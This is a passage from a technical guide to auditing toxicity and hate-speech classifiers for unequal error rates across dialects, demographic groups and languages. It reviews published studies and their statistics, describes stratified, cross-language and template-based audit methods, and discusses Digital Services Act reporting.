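The significance tests in the same study contain a mistake that other auditors could easily repeat. The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group, calculated the flag rate in each sample, and ran a t-test that treated the 1,000 rates as separate observations. This gave t = 121 for the hate-speech ratio of 2.57.

The size of t then depends on how often the computer repeats the draw. Four times as many repeats would have doubled it without adding a single tweet to the data. For one sample of 1,000 tweets per group,

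t = (0.049 − 0.019) ÷ √(0.049 × 0.951 ÷ 1,000 + 0.019 × 0.981 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 3.7,

which is still strong evidence of a difference. The keyword tests used samples of only 100 tweets. There the same calculation gives about 1.0 for the ratio of 0.90 and about 1.5 for the ratio of 2.73, and neither would count as significant.

These corrected values are too pessimistic about the study as a whole, because the researchers had far more than 100 tweets. Their percentages imply at least 18,000 tweets containing each word from each group. Running the classifiers on all of them and then resampling the tweets' authors would have been better.

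The smallest rates also look wrong. In the b-word column, the 25,000-tweet classifier's two rates for black-aligned tweets add up to 100.5%, which is impossible if each tweet gets one label. The average probably left out samples with no hate speech, because no rate in the keyword results is below 1%, or one tweet in 100. Including those samples would raise the ratio from 1.15 to about 1.3, though either ratio is based on hate speech labels for only roughly 1% of tweets.

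### A topic that was mostly dialect

The next attempt, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020), used a topic model. After removing spam and duplicates from the largest of the five datasets, Davidson and Bhattacharya had 75,023 tweets, 32% of which raters had labelled abusive or hateful. They tried models with 10 to 60 topics, chose 30, and could agree on names for 23 of them, including sports, food and American politics.

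Most topics had little connection with either AAE or the abuse labels, but two stood out. One, which the researchers called "cursing", was much more common in tweets that resembled AAE, especially those that raters had labelled abusive. They estimated that a tweet with an 80% probability of being AAE would draw more than half of its content from this topic. The other, which mixed cursing with pornography, was common in abusive tweets but became rarer as the probability of AAE rose.

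A preference for contested subjects probably doesn't explain why AAE tweets in this dataset were labeled abusive more often. For instance, a topic about the war in Syria and other conflicts was less common in AAE-like tweets, and about equally common in abusive and normal tweets.

The words that define the "cursing" topic include "ass", the b-word and the n-word, and one of its most typical tweets complains about having to be in Mississippi, so the topic isn't really a subject. Holding it fixed would also hold dialect and profanity fixed, which is the risk with topic models described earlier.

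Davidson and Bhattacharya estimated how much of each topic a tweet contains, given its dialect and label. A stratified audit would instead estimate how often AAE and other tweets on the same topic get the label. They examined only human labels, so the results don't directly measure a classifier's errors. They also gave the topic model both the AAE probability and the abuse label as inputs, so some of the link between "cursing" and AAE may come from the method.

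Their text cleaning may also have strengthened the link. They dropped every word that appeared in fewer than five tweets, which removed 57,392 of the 65,961 distinct words. Dropping rare words is normal practice, but it probably removed many dialect spellings and left common swear words as markers of the dialect.

To reuse the design, an auditor could leave dialect and label out of the topic model, manually sort the "cursing" tweets by subject, and then compare a classifier's errors within each subject.

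### Equally difficult items at Google

Beutel and colleagues came closer to a full stratified audit, because they had human ratings of the items and demographic details that a small number of users had volunteered. They did not name the product or the groups, and they left the actual error rates out of their charts.

They held difficulty fixed by comparing items that raters had found equally borderline. Several raters judged whether each item broke the policy, and the average of their judgements was the item's score, from 0 to 1.

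Beutel and colleagues report raw false positive ratios of 5.3 for Group 1 and 2.18 for Group 2. When they discuss fixes, they give starting ratios of 2.62 and 1.76 for the same original model. They don't explain the change, but the lower figures are very probably the ratios after matching on rater score, because their charts for every version of the model break the false positive rate down by that score and they note in a footnote that the ratios compare average rates. If so, borderline items explain a good deal of Group 1's raw ratio and less of Group 2's. It isn't clear how they weighted the score bands when averaging.

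| Version of the model | Group 1 ratio | Group 2 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear model, raw | 5.3 | 2.18 |
| Original linear model, probably matched | 2.62 | 1.76 |
| Small neural network | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Neural network with adversarial training for Group 1 | 1.04 | Not given |
| Neural network with a correlation penalty for Group 1 | 1.05 | 1.31 |
| Neural network with penalties for both groups | Not given | 1.11 |

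Replacing the linear model with a small neural network, a change not aimed at fairness, produced the largest single improvement for Group 1. It cut the ratio from 2.62 to 1.44 and lowered the group's false positive rate. Much of the matched gap was therefore avoidable and came from using a model too simple for the data.

For adversarial training, the researchers added a second part to the network that tries to guess a user's group from the model's internal representation of an acceptable item. The main model learns to make that guess hard. This nearly closed the gap, but the training was unstable, so they tried a simpler method that adds a penalty to the model's usual training objective:

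minimise Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · |Corr(f(x), s)|.

Here L measures how far the model's score f(xᵢ) is from the average rating yᵢ, s is group membership, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The correlation covers only acceptable items, so the penalty discourages scoring one group's acceptable items higher than everyone else's. Training requires users' group membership, but using the trained model does not.

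A ratio of false positive rates can improve while every group's rate gets worse. The neural network's ratio for Group 2 fell from 1.76 to 1.25, but the false positive rate rose for Group 2 and for everyone else. For example, the ratio would fall by this much if Group 2's rate rose from 8.8% to 10% and the rate for others rose from 5% to 8%, even though more of Group 2's acceptable items would be flagged. Adding penalties for both groups brought the ratio down to 1.11, again without lowering Group 2's own rate. An auditor checking a fix should therefore ask for each group's rate before and after.

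The paper also gives two different ratios for Group 2 under the plain neural network, 1.25 and 1.37. The researchers say the Group 1 penalty slightly helped Group 2, lowering its ratio from 1.37 to 1.31. That drop is smaller than the unexplained difference between 1.25 and 1.37, so it's weak evidence that fixing one group's gap helps another. The error bars don't resolve this because they show only how much results varied when the researchers retrained the model ten times, and leave out the uncertainty from having so few users with known demographics.

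Difficulty can also mean that a text is unlike most others. In *Centering the Margins*, Raman, Fleisig and Klein (2023) identified the most unusual 5% of about 20,600 news-site comments, once by their text and once by the combination of groups they mentioned. They didn't hold topic fixed. Perspective and two open models made larger errors on both kinds of comment, with average squared error up to 68.4% higher for unusual text and up to 70.4% higher for unusual combinations of groups. Comments about rarely mentioned groups may also be worded unusually, so an auditor could compare groups among comments that are about equally typical.

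### Keywords in place of groups at Twitter

Yee and colleagues had no demographic data when they audited the model that kept mildly abusive English tweets out of Twitter's recommendations. They treated the tweets containing a given word as a group and compared them with all other tweets, whereas Davidson and colleagues held a word fixed and compared two groups of authors.

They also chose words using the simple model described earlier, which was trained to recognise wrongly flagged tweets. From its vocabulary of 6,313 words, they took the 350 that most strongly predicted a false positive and sorted them into themes.

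Any auditor would have listed some of the themes, such as identity terms and reclaimed slurs. Others would have been easy to miss, including politicians' names, political labels from "conservative" to "communist", sexual words, and news subjects such as abortion and the Taliban. The method is therefore a good way to choose topics for a stratified audit, because it finds subjects on which the classifier makes many mistakes.

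However, the ranking reflects how well a word predicts that a tweet is a false positive, which differs from the word's false positive rate. Suppose that 50 of 100 tweets with one word are harmless and the classifier flags 25 of those, while 90 of 100 tweets with another word are harmless and it flags 27. The first word has the higher false positive rate, at 50% compared with 30%, but the second is the better predictor because 27 of its 100 tweets are false positives, compared with 25 for the first. Words that often appear in real abuse can therefore rank too low.

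To reduce the errors, Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the problem words to the training data. Most such tweets are harmless, and the original training data had too few of them. They left political and sexual words for later work. They then tested 33 keywords using the BPSN AUC, where a low value means false positives are likely.

The AUC rose for some words and fell for others, and did not improve significantly for many. The difference between the best and worst keywords shrank from 0.317 to 0.264, but the standard deviation across keywords barely changed, from 0.063 to 0.062, so the gain came mostly from the extremes. Overall accuracy fell slightly. Yee and colleagues judged the new model better than the old one but called the fairness improvements minimal.

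The extra data helped with some words and not others, but neither the amount added for a word nor the share of it that was abusive predicted the change. Sorting the words into eight themes didn't explain the difference either, as results improved for words about gender but not for insulting words for women. Small samples may be part of the reason. The test set had 7,094 tweets with "fuckin" but only 79 with "privileged", of which 24 were abusive.

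None of this holds topic fixed. Tweets with the word "Ethiopian" may score badly because the model mishandles the nationality, or because many of them were about a war. Comparing them with tweets on the same subject that mention other nationalities would help separate the two explanations.

### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

Hartmann and colleagues ran the fullest audit of commercial services, sending about five million queries to five of them between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets and compared eight target groups. The table shows false positive rates on Civil Comments, which contains longer comments from news sites, and on HateXplain, which contains short posts, many of them openly hateful. The last column shows missed hate in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of statements that attack groups without using slurs.

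| Service | False positives, Civil Comments | False positives, HateXplain | Missed hate, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | About 54% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 75.4% |

The published miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33.2%, but this is probably a misprint. Half of the statements were hateful, so the published accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.

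Perspective's false positive rate depends heavily on the kind of text. It was 39 points higher on HateXplain than on Civil Comments. If the share of harmless text resembling HateXplain were 20 percentage points higher for one group on a site than for another, that alone could produce a gap of nearly 8 points in their false positive rates. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting each dataset separately, but they didn't hold topic fixed within a dataset, and they acknowledge that their comparison of groups assumes similar text for every group.

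The audit also balanced the data so that half of each group's texts were hateful, which makes the accuracy figures comparable but doesn't change the topic mix. For the overall results on Civil Comments and ToxiGen, it kept only texts on which all annotators agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the disputed cases, where services are likely to make the most mistakes.

Google's service had the most extreme group results. On ToxiGen, its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups. It flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Subject matter may explain some of these errors, since "weapon", "Hindu" and "tax" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives on ToxiGen and HateXplain.

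A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the group named in each sentence with a dominant one and left the rest unchanged. The first experiment had led them to expect a strong bias against Muslims in Google's service, but the swaps did not show one. They suggest that other words in the original texts, such as "Islam", had caused the errors. A site that used the service would still have lost harmless posts about Muslims, and making only the word "Muslim" neutral would not have fixed the problem.

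Other gaps remained when only the group named in the sentence changed. Every service scored sentences about LGBTQIA+ people higher than the matching sentences about the dominant group, in both template sentences and real posts. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people usually scored lower than the matching words for white people. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test.

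Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and sorted them by type. About half of Google's were neutral or descriptive statements, while Perspective's most common type was harmless text containing slurs. The two researchers also judged that between 2% (Microsoft) and 13% (Perspective) of the false positives were actually hateful, and they were unsure about another 9% to 17%. Label errors on this scale could easily account for a small difference between groups.

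These results cover only English and describe the services as they were in 2024. Other recent work covers different systems. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audits hate-speech moderation on Twitch, and *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) follows language models over time. The 2026 studies by Wang and Song and by Törnberg, mentioned earlier, tested language models on matched sentences, which holds topic and nearly everything else fixed. Sabadin and colleagues tested current safety filters on cases that differ in what a message does, such as attacking someone or showing solidarity, rather than in topic.

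Some evidence suggests that topic affects language-model filters too. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study by Mahomed and colleagues, who had GPT write 3,309 plot summaries for 100 popular American television shows. OpenAI's moderation system flagged a substantial share of the summaries, and some genres were linked to more flags than others. If groups on a site write about different genres, that alone could make their flag rates differ.

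An auditor who had kept the scores could add topic to an audit like the one by Hartmann and colleagues without making new queries. Their group comparison on Civil Comments used 19,228 comments. If these were spread evenly over eight groups and ten topics, each group would have about 120 harmless comments on each topic. By the earlier calculation, this is just enough to detect an average gap of 3 points between two groups, but far too few to tell which topics the gap comes from.

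## Audits within and across languages

The same toxicity score can mean different things in two languages, even when one model produces both scores. Where it is fair to hold language fixed, an auditor should first measure the gaps between demographic groups within each language, using the site's threshold for that language, and only then compare those gaps across languages. Most multilingual studies compare only the languages and don't measure differences between groups within each one.

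### Why a score of 0.8 can mean two things

A model learns fewer of a language's insults if its training data contains little abuse in that language. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which the service scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Developers often fill these gaps with text machine-translated from English, which rarely contains local slang.

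Annotators in different countries may also disagree about what counts as toxic. *Unified Game Moderation* (2025) describes using GPT-4o-mini to relabel 15 datasets in several languages. The share of lines labeled toxic barely changed in a Russian and a Japanese dataset but changed substantially in others, perhaps because the original annotators had used different standards.

Even a model that reads two languages equally well can produce scores with different meanings, because abuse is more common in some places than others. Suppose the scores are correct probabilities for a dataset that is half toxic, like the one Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against. If a share π of the comments in a language is toxic, and toxic and harmless comments each get the same spread of scores as in that dataset, then a comment with score s is toxic with probability

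sπ ÷ [sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π)].

For a score of 0.8, this gives 26% in a language where 8% of comments are toxic and 7.5% where 2% are.

### How researchers separated German from its content

*Toxic Bias*, the paper by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues that found the German bias mentioned earlier, began with about 2.7 million tweets from eleven European countries. Perspective's median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 in the other countries. German speakers might actually have been ruder, so the researchers looked for ways to hold the content fixed.

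Researchers machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions for toxicity. The German versions scored higher by a median of 0.085. The same software left the scores of Italian tweets almost unchanged (a median difference of −0.006), so the German gap is less likely to come from translation softening insults. The researchers also translated Italian tweets into both German and English and report similar results, without giving figures. Summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English scored higher in German too. A handful of exact values made up more than a tenth of all German scores, which points to a fault in the model.

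At a threshold of 0.7, a site would remove about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English translation. Across all thresholds, the median increase was about 430%, or more than five times as many.

Another of the study's findings, that Perspective exaggerates most for the most toxic tweets, is weaker than it looks. Nogara and colleagues base it on the difference between the German and English scores, which rises steeply with the German score (a correlation of 0.9). But nearly all the English scores are close to zero, so the difference is close to the German score and is bound to correlate with it.

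The study also had no human toxicity labels, so it can't show which language's scores were more accurate. It is still strong evidence that Perspective scored the same content differently in the two languages.

Portuguese has a similar problem. *From One to Many* (2024) translated 50 hateful English sentences into five languages, and 34 of them scored higher in Portuguese than in English. An earlier study it cites translated comments from Portuguese into English, and the scores fell. Translation software that softens the text can't explain both results, because it would have lowered the Portuguese scores in the first test.

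These figures may not describe the current model, because Jigsaw retrained it without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026, and once the service closes at the end of the year, nobody will be able to score a new translation or repeat the German test. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Where those datasets have human labels, an auditor can still compare the scores with the labels in each language after fetching the texts from their original sources.

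### Running the audit

1. Sort the comments by language, with separate strata for mixed text and for text whose language the software can't identify. Subasi and Chudziak kept the 74 of their 790 video clips (9.4%) that had no confident language label, because dropping them could hide worse treatment.
2. Check calibration, which means whether scores match observed toxicity rates. In each language, have native speakers label a random sample from each band of scores. If they call 60% of the English comments scoring around 0.8 toxic, but only 25% of the German ones, the scores aren't comparable. Where there are enough comments, repeat the check for each group.
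3. Find out which threshold the site uses in each language, and compute the gap between groups at that threshold.
4. Compute the gap again with thresholds that give every language the same overall false positive rate.
5. Compare the gaps across languages, with an interval for the difference between them.

The fourth step helps distinguish a badly placed threshold from worse treatment of one group. In this invented example, the two groups wrote equal numbers of harmless comments in each language.

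| Harmless comments | Threshold | Group A flagged | Group B flagged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.80 | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| German, as deployed | 0.80 | 9% | 12% | 3 points |
| German, threshold raised | 0.93 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1 point |

At the current threshold, the gap between groups is larger in German than in English. But the site wrongly flags far more harmless comments in German, whichever group they come from. When the German threshold is raised so that the overall rate of these errors matches the English rate of 3%, the German gap falls to 1 point. The site could therefore shrink the German gap by raising its threshold, after checking how much more abuse it would miss. Something else, such as dialect or identity terms, must explain the English gap.

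Comparing gaps between languages takes a lot of data. With 1,000 harmless comments per group in each language, the 95% interval for the one-point difference between the first two gaps runs from −2.1 to 4.1 points. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 19,300 harmless comments per group in each language. Few audits will have that many, so most should report the gap in each language and avoid ranking the languages by it.

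Some developers already set thresholds by language. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), on a translation system for 1,600 languages, describes a check for translations that add toxicity. Each language's threshold is chosen so that the check flags about 5% of harmless, professionally written sentences, which were available in 207 languages. This is a sensible starting point for a site too, but edited prose is easy to classify, and the same threshold could flag a much larger share of harmless slang. The 5% figure also doesn't measure how much abuse the check misses.

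### Gaps between groups inside a language

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which Jigsaw commissioned, extended the HateCheck test statements to ten more languages. Native speakers wrote 36,582 statements, adapting the English ones where a literal translation would have sounded wrong. Each language has equal numbers of template statements about each of seven groups, so an auditor can compare groups within a language using sentences that differ only in the group named.

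They used the suite to test a multilingual model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech. The table reports macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. Missed hate and false flags both lower the score.

| Language | Lowest-scoring group | Highest-scoring group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Gay people, 56.4 | Women, 70.9 | 14.5 |
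| Italian | Disabled people, 64.4 | Immigrants, 72.4 | 8.0 |
| Mandarin | Black people, 66.7 | Women, 74.5 | 7.8 |

The model's overall scores ranged from 58.1 in Hindi to 71.5 in Mandarin, a spread of 13.4. The spread between demographic groups within French was slightly larger. The overall French score was an unremarkable 67.6, so comparing only languages would have given no reason to investigate French.

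The table shows the highest and lowest of seven figures, so chance exaggerates the differences, and the published results have no confidence intervals. Macro F1 also doesn't distinguish between missing hate against gay people and flagging harmless statements about them. An audit would need to separate these two errors.

Comparisons between languages are even less exact, because the statements aren't translations of one another. But some differences are probably too large for that alone to explain. The model wrongly flagged 19% of positive statements about groups in Italian and 60% in Hindi. It caught 77% of hateful statements containing slurs in Portuguese but only 43% in Spanish, though it had trained on both languages.

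### Current models and safety filters

Sabadin and colleagues used the same statements in their 2026 test of five open systems. One system, a conventional toxicity classifier, gave harmless look-alikes of hate a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a single threshold of 0.5, the kind of error people get depends largely on the language. Separate thresholds for each language wouldn't fix the problem, because the classifier's AUC for telling implicit hate from the look-alikes was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, little better than chance.

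The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard did much better in nine of the eleven languages, with AUCs from 0.77 to 0.84, but its AUC was only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi. PolyGuard, a moderation model trained on 17 languages including both, also scored low in those two. A site could get a usable filter in German by adjusting the threshold, but in Arabic any threshold would flag a lot of harmless text, miss a lot of hate, or both. At its default threshold, PolyGuard flagged 69% of harmless look-alikes in Arabic, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of implicit hate, more than in any language except Hindi.

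Some of the differences in this test are no larger than chance would produce. Qwen3Guard's rates of wrongly flagging harmless statements, including the English and Hindi rates given near the start, differed by up to 11.2 points across languages. Even if the true rates were identical, the measured rates would differ by about 11.6 points by chance, because many of the statements come from the same few templates.

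Test suites don't reflect how rare hate is on a real site. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. Only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Neither Perspective's identity-attack score nor GPT-5.1 could catch most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text, and both did particularly badly in non-European languages. Perspective and similar models were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores could still help human moderators decide what to read first.

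Even this dataset is too small for an audit of missed hate by target group. Its random sample of 240,000 tweets across the eight languages contained 706 hateful tweets, 30 to 180 per language. Dividing 180 tweets evenly among seven target groups leaves about 26 each, so a miss rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 19 points. An auditor has to oversample likely hate and weight the results, or use test statements written for the audit.

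Many developers translate English tests instead. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a safety filter for language models, tests the filter in other languages by machine-translating English benchmarks. This holds content fixed, as the German study did, but a good result on translated English doesn't show that the filter works on what people write in those languages.

The cause of an error may also differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined models that wrongly refuse to rewrite hate speech in milder words. More than 30% of the Spanish texts that one model refused contained swear words, compared with 4% to 8% of the refused French texts across the models tested. This may be because the Spanish test data contain more swearing. Still, an auditor who finds what triggers false positives in one language shouldn't assume that the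 same thing triggers them in another.

### Mixed text, dialects and groups that change across borders

If a site chooses the threshold by detected language, a code-switched comment may get the threshold for either language, and neither may suit it. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a Hindi test suite, adds six kinds of multilingual test to 28 monolingual ones, and every model tested did very poorly on the multilingual cases.

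A system can fail on romanised text because of its design rather than because the text is inherently difficult. One of the five systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested was a keyword list whose Hindi entries are in Devanagari script. It flagged no romanised Hindi, so it missed all of the implicit hate, while the conventional classifier missed 19%. An auditor should therefore treat each script as its own stratum.

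A language label can also hide large differences between dialects. The Spanish in Multilingual HateCheck is Argentinian, the Portuguese Brazilian and the Arabic Egyptian. Slurs vary between countries, so the model's poor result on Spanish slurs may partly reflect a mismatch with the Spanish in its training data, and it might not hold for Spanish from Spain. Tonneau and colleagues took separate samples of English tweets from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya, which is a good approach, though only about a quarter of users gave a location. Language filters tend to discard some dialects, such as AAE, so auditors need to check for this loss before comparing dialects.

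The groups are harder to match across languages. Röttger and colleagues chose seven for each language to suit the local context. Women appear in all ten languages, but lower-caste people appear only in Hindi. Comparing languages by their average gap over all groups would therefore mean comparing different groups. Even groups with the same label can differ, since "immigrants" in Italy and in China are different people with different legal rights.

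Whether a post counts as an attack can depend on local law. A post calling gay people criminals is abuse in Spain, but in a country that bans gay sex it might be a complaint about the law. The suite's definition of a protected group broadly follows American, British and EU law, so an auditor who uses it in Arabic or Mandarin is applying a Western standard. That may be right for a company with one worldwide policy, but the auditor should state the choice in the write-up.

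The safest approach is to use the site's policy as the standard in every language and have local annotators judge how it applies. The auditor can then compare gaps across languages for the few group categories that mean roughly the same thing in each language, and report gaps for the other categories only within each language.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

EU law now requires at least the largest platforms to report accuracy figures by language. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act contains the general duty to report on automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026). Article 42(2)(c) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give the accuracy indicators for each official language of the member states. A 2024 implementing regulation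 specifies accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because it also depends on the rule-breaking items that stayed up.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in the new common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

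| Platform | Breakdown | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 24 languages | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 24 languages | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| X | 7 languages | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| TikTok | By country | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | By country | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| YouTube (user content) | By country | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
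| Pinterest | None | 92% | 96% | 93% |

The entry for LinkedIn is uncertain, because Trujillo and colleagues also say in one place that it reports by country. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language, since Belgium has three official languages and German is official in several member states.

The figures aren't comparable between platforms either. If all three come from the same set of items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules:

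(1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision].

This gives about 1% for YouTube and 96% for TikTok, so the two companies must have tested their systems on very different material. At 1%, a system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9%. For Snapchat the formula gives 145%, which is impossible, so its three figures can't all come from the same set of items. They may be averages over countries.

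Error rates reported by language wouldn't reveal gaps between demographic groups, even if the rates were perfectly accurate. Suppose a majority group writes 95% of the harmless French posts and a minority writes the other 5%. If the platform wrongly removes 2% of the majority's harmless French posts and 10% of the minority's, the overall false positive rate for French is 2.4%. If it also wrongly removes 2.4% of every group's harmless German posts, the report shows the same rate for both languages, although the minority loses harmless French posts at five times the majority's rate. If the minority's rate doubled to 20%, the overall French rate would rise only to 2.9%.

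The required indicators don't include a false positive rate, and platforms may combine hate speech with spam, nudity and every other violation. The indicators also leave out languages that aren't official in any member state, such as Arabic, in which automated systems do particularly badly.

The Act's public database of individual moderation decisions can't fill the gap. The eight platforms sent it 630 million records in the second half of 2025, but the records contain no information linking a decision to a particular post or user. An outside auditor would need the posts themselves to add group and toxicity labels. Article 40 gives researchers a way to get platform data, though Trujillo and colleagues note substantial barriers in practice.

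## Keeping the text fixed with templates and paired sentences

Comments on the same topic still differ in length, tone and wording, so a score gap between groups within a topic can have causes other than the group. An auditor can remove those differences by writing the test sentences. If two sentences differ only in the group they name, or only in their dialect, any difference between their scores must come from that feature. This method needs no demographic data about real users.

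### Swapping identity terms

Dixon, Li and colleagues developed the approach at Jigsaw in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), after early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the share of toxic comments was similar to the 9.6% in a test set from the same source, about 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, and a model could lower its training error by giving higher scores to comments with that word.

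To measure the effect, they wrote templates with a gap for an identity term, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [identity]" (toxic). Filling the gaps with a wide range of terms gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Their summary measure adds up how far each term's false positive rate lies from the overall rate:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

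They then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the affected terms to the training data, and the measure fell from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random passages raised it to 77.7, so the improvement came from the identity terms rather than the extra text. These sums are too large for a single model, whose total across 51 terms can be at most 51. They probably cover all ten training runs of each model, in which case a typical term's rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the fix and about 10 after it.

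Audit results depend heavily on which sentences are used. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 43 rewordings of five Jigsaw templates, for example replacing "is a" with "can be described as a". On the reworded sentences, the false positive measure for their model fell by 25% and the matching measure for missed abuse rose by 127%. One template produced 95% of the original test sentences. An auditor should write many templates, report results for each, and resample whole templates when computing an interval, because thousands of sentences from one template are close to a single test.

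### Counterfactual token fairness

The same swap works on real comments. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define counterfactual token fairness as the requirement that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every comment x and every version x′ with one identity term exchanged for another, where f is the classifier's score and ε is a tolerance. Their baseline model failed badly. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. On short harmless comments from an internet forum, swapping identity terms changed the score by 0.14 on average.

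A model can pass this test and still flag harmless sentences. One of their fixes replaced every listed identity term with the same marker, which cut the average difference to zero. But "Some people are straight" then scored 0.61, the same as the sentence about gay people, so a site using a threshold of 0.5 would remove both. For identity terms missing from the list, the average difference barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.090. An auditor should therefore report the scores as well as the differences, and include terms that the developer didn't train on. Keeping the sign of each difference also helps, because an average of absolute values doesn't show which group fares worse.

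### HateCheck

Simple templates test few of the ways people discuss a group. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate and reviewed earlier research to find likely weaknesses in classifiers. They turned these into 29 tests. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, including denials ("No Muslim deserves to die") and posts that quote abuse to condemn it.

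Five trained annotators labelled each statement. The researchers dropped the 22 statements on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all other statements from the same templates. The table covers the templates that appear for all seven groups. It shows the accuracy of Perspective's identity-attack score and of two classifiers trained on public tweets.

| Target group | Trained on 25,000 tweets | Trained on 100,000 tweets | Perspective |
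|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

The two trained classifiers use the same kind of language model, so their different weak spots probably come from the training data. Perspective was about equally accurate for every group, but it wrongly flagged 96% of the denials and more than 80% of the posts condemning hate. A classifier can therefore treat groups equally in a paired test and still harm them unequally on a site, because the people who most often answer abuse against their own group will have the largest number of harmless posts removed.

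Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks the particular weakness tested. Coverage also varies by language. Röttger and colleagues left reclaimed slurs out of the multilingual version because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

### Writing the same message in two dialects

Dialect tests try to keep the message fixed and change how the author expresses it. This is harder than swapping one word, and some studies that seem to keep the message fixed compare different messages.

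Ghimire's November 2025 demonstration contains both designs. Its interactive tool offers true pairs, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying". But the toxic-bert result given earlier comes from two separate collections of 10,000 tweets each, with average scores of 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. The tweets can differ in topic and swearing as well as dialect, so this is a raw gap. Ghimire also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless in order to calculate false positive rates, and acknowledged that some might not be. The study therefore doesn't support its conclusion that the model penalises people for "saying the exact same thing in a different dialect", though it may well be true.

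Törnberg's test of 19 language models, mentioned earlier, used true pairs. The toxicity test had 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying nine features from published descriptions of the dialect, including habitual "be", "ain't", double negatives and dropping "is" or "are". Swearing isn't one of the nine, so differences in profanity can't easily explain the 9-point average gap. This is some evidence that grammar matters more than Harris and colleagues' search for grammatical features had suggested, though they tested older classifiers.

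Twenty angry messages, however, are too narrow a sample to show much about everyday chat. The models also received texts in mixed batches of ten, often with both dialects side by side. That may have made the dialect stand out more than it would on a site that scores each comment separately.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, August 2026) reports a much larger paired test of filters that block harmful requests to image generators. It starts with 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English. GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into five dialects, including AAE, Chicano English and Jamaican English, for 23,080 pairs.

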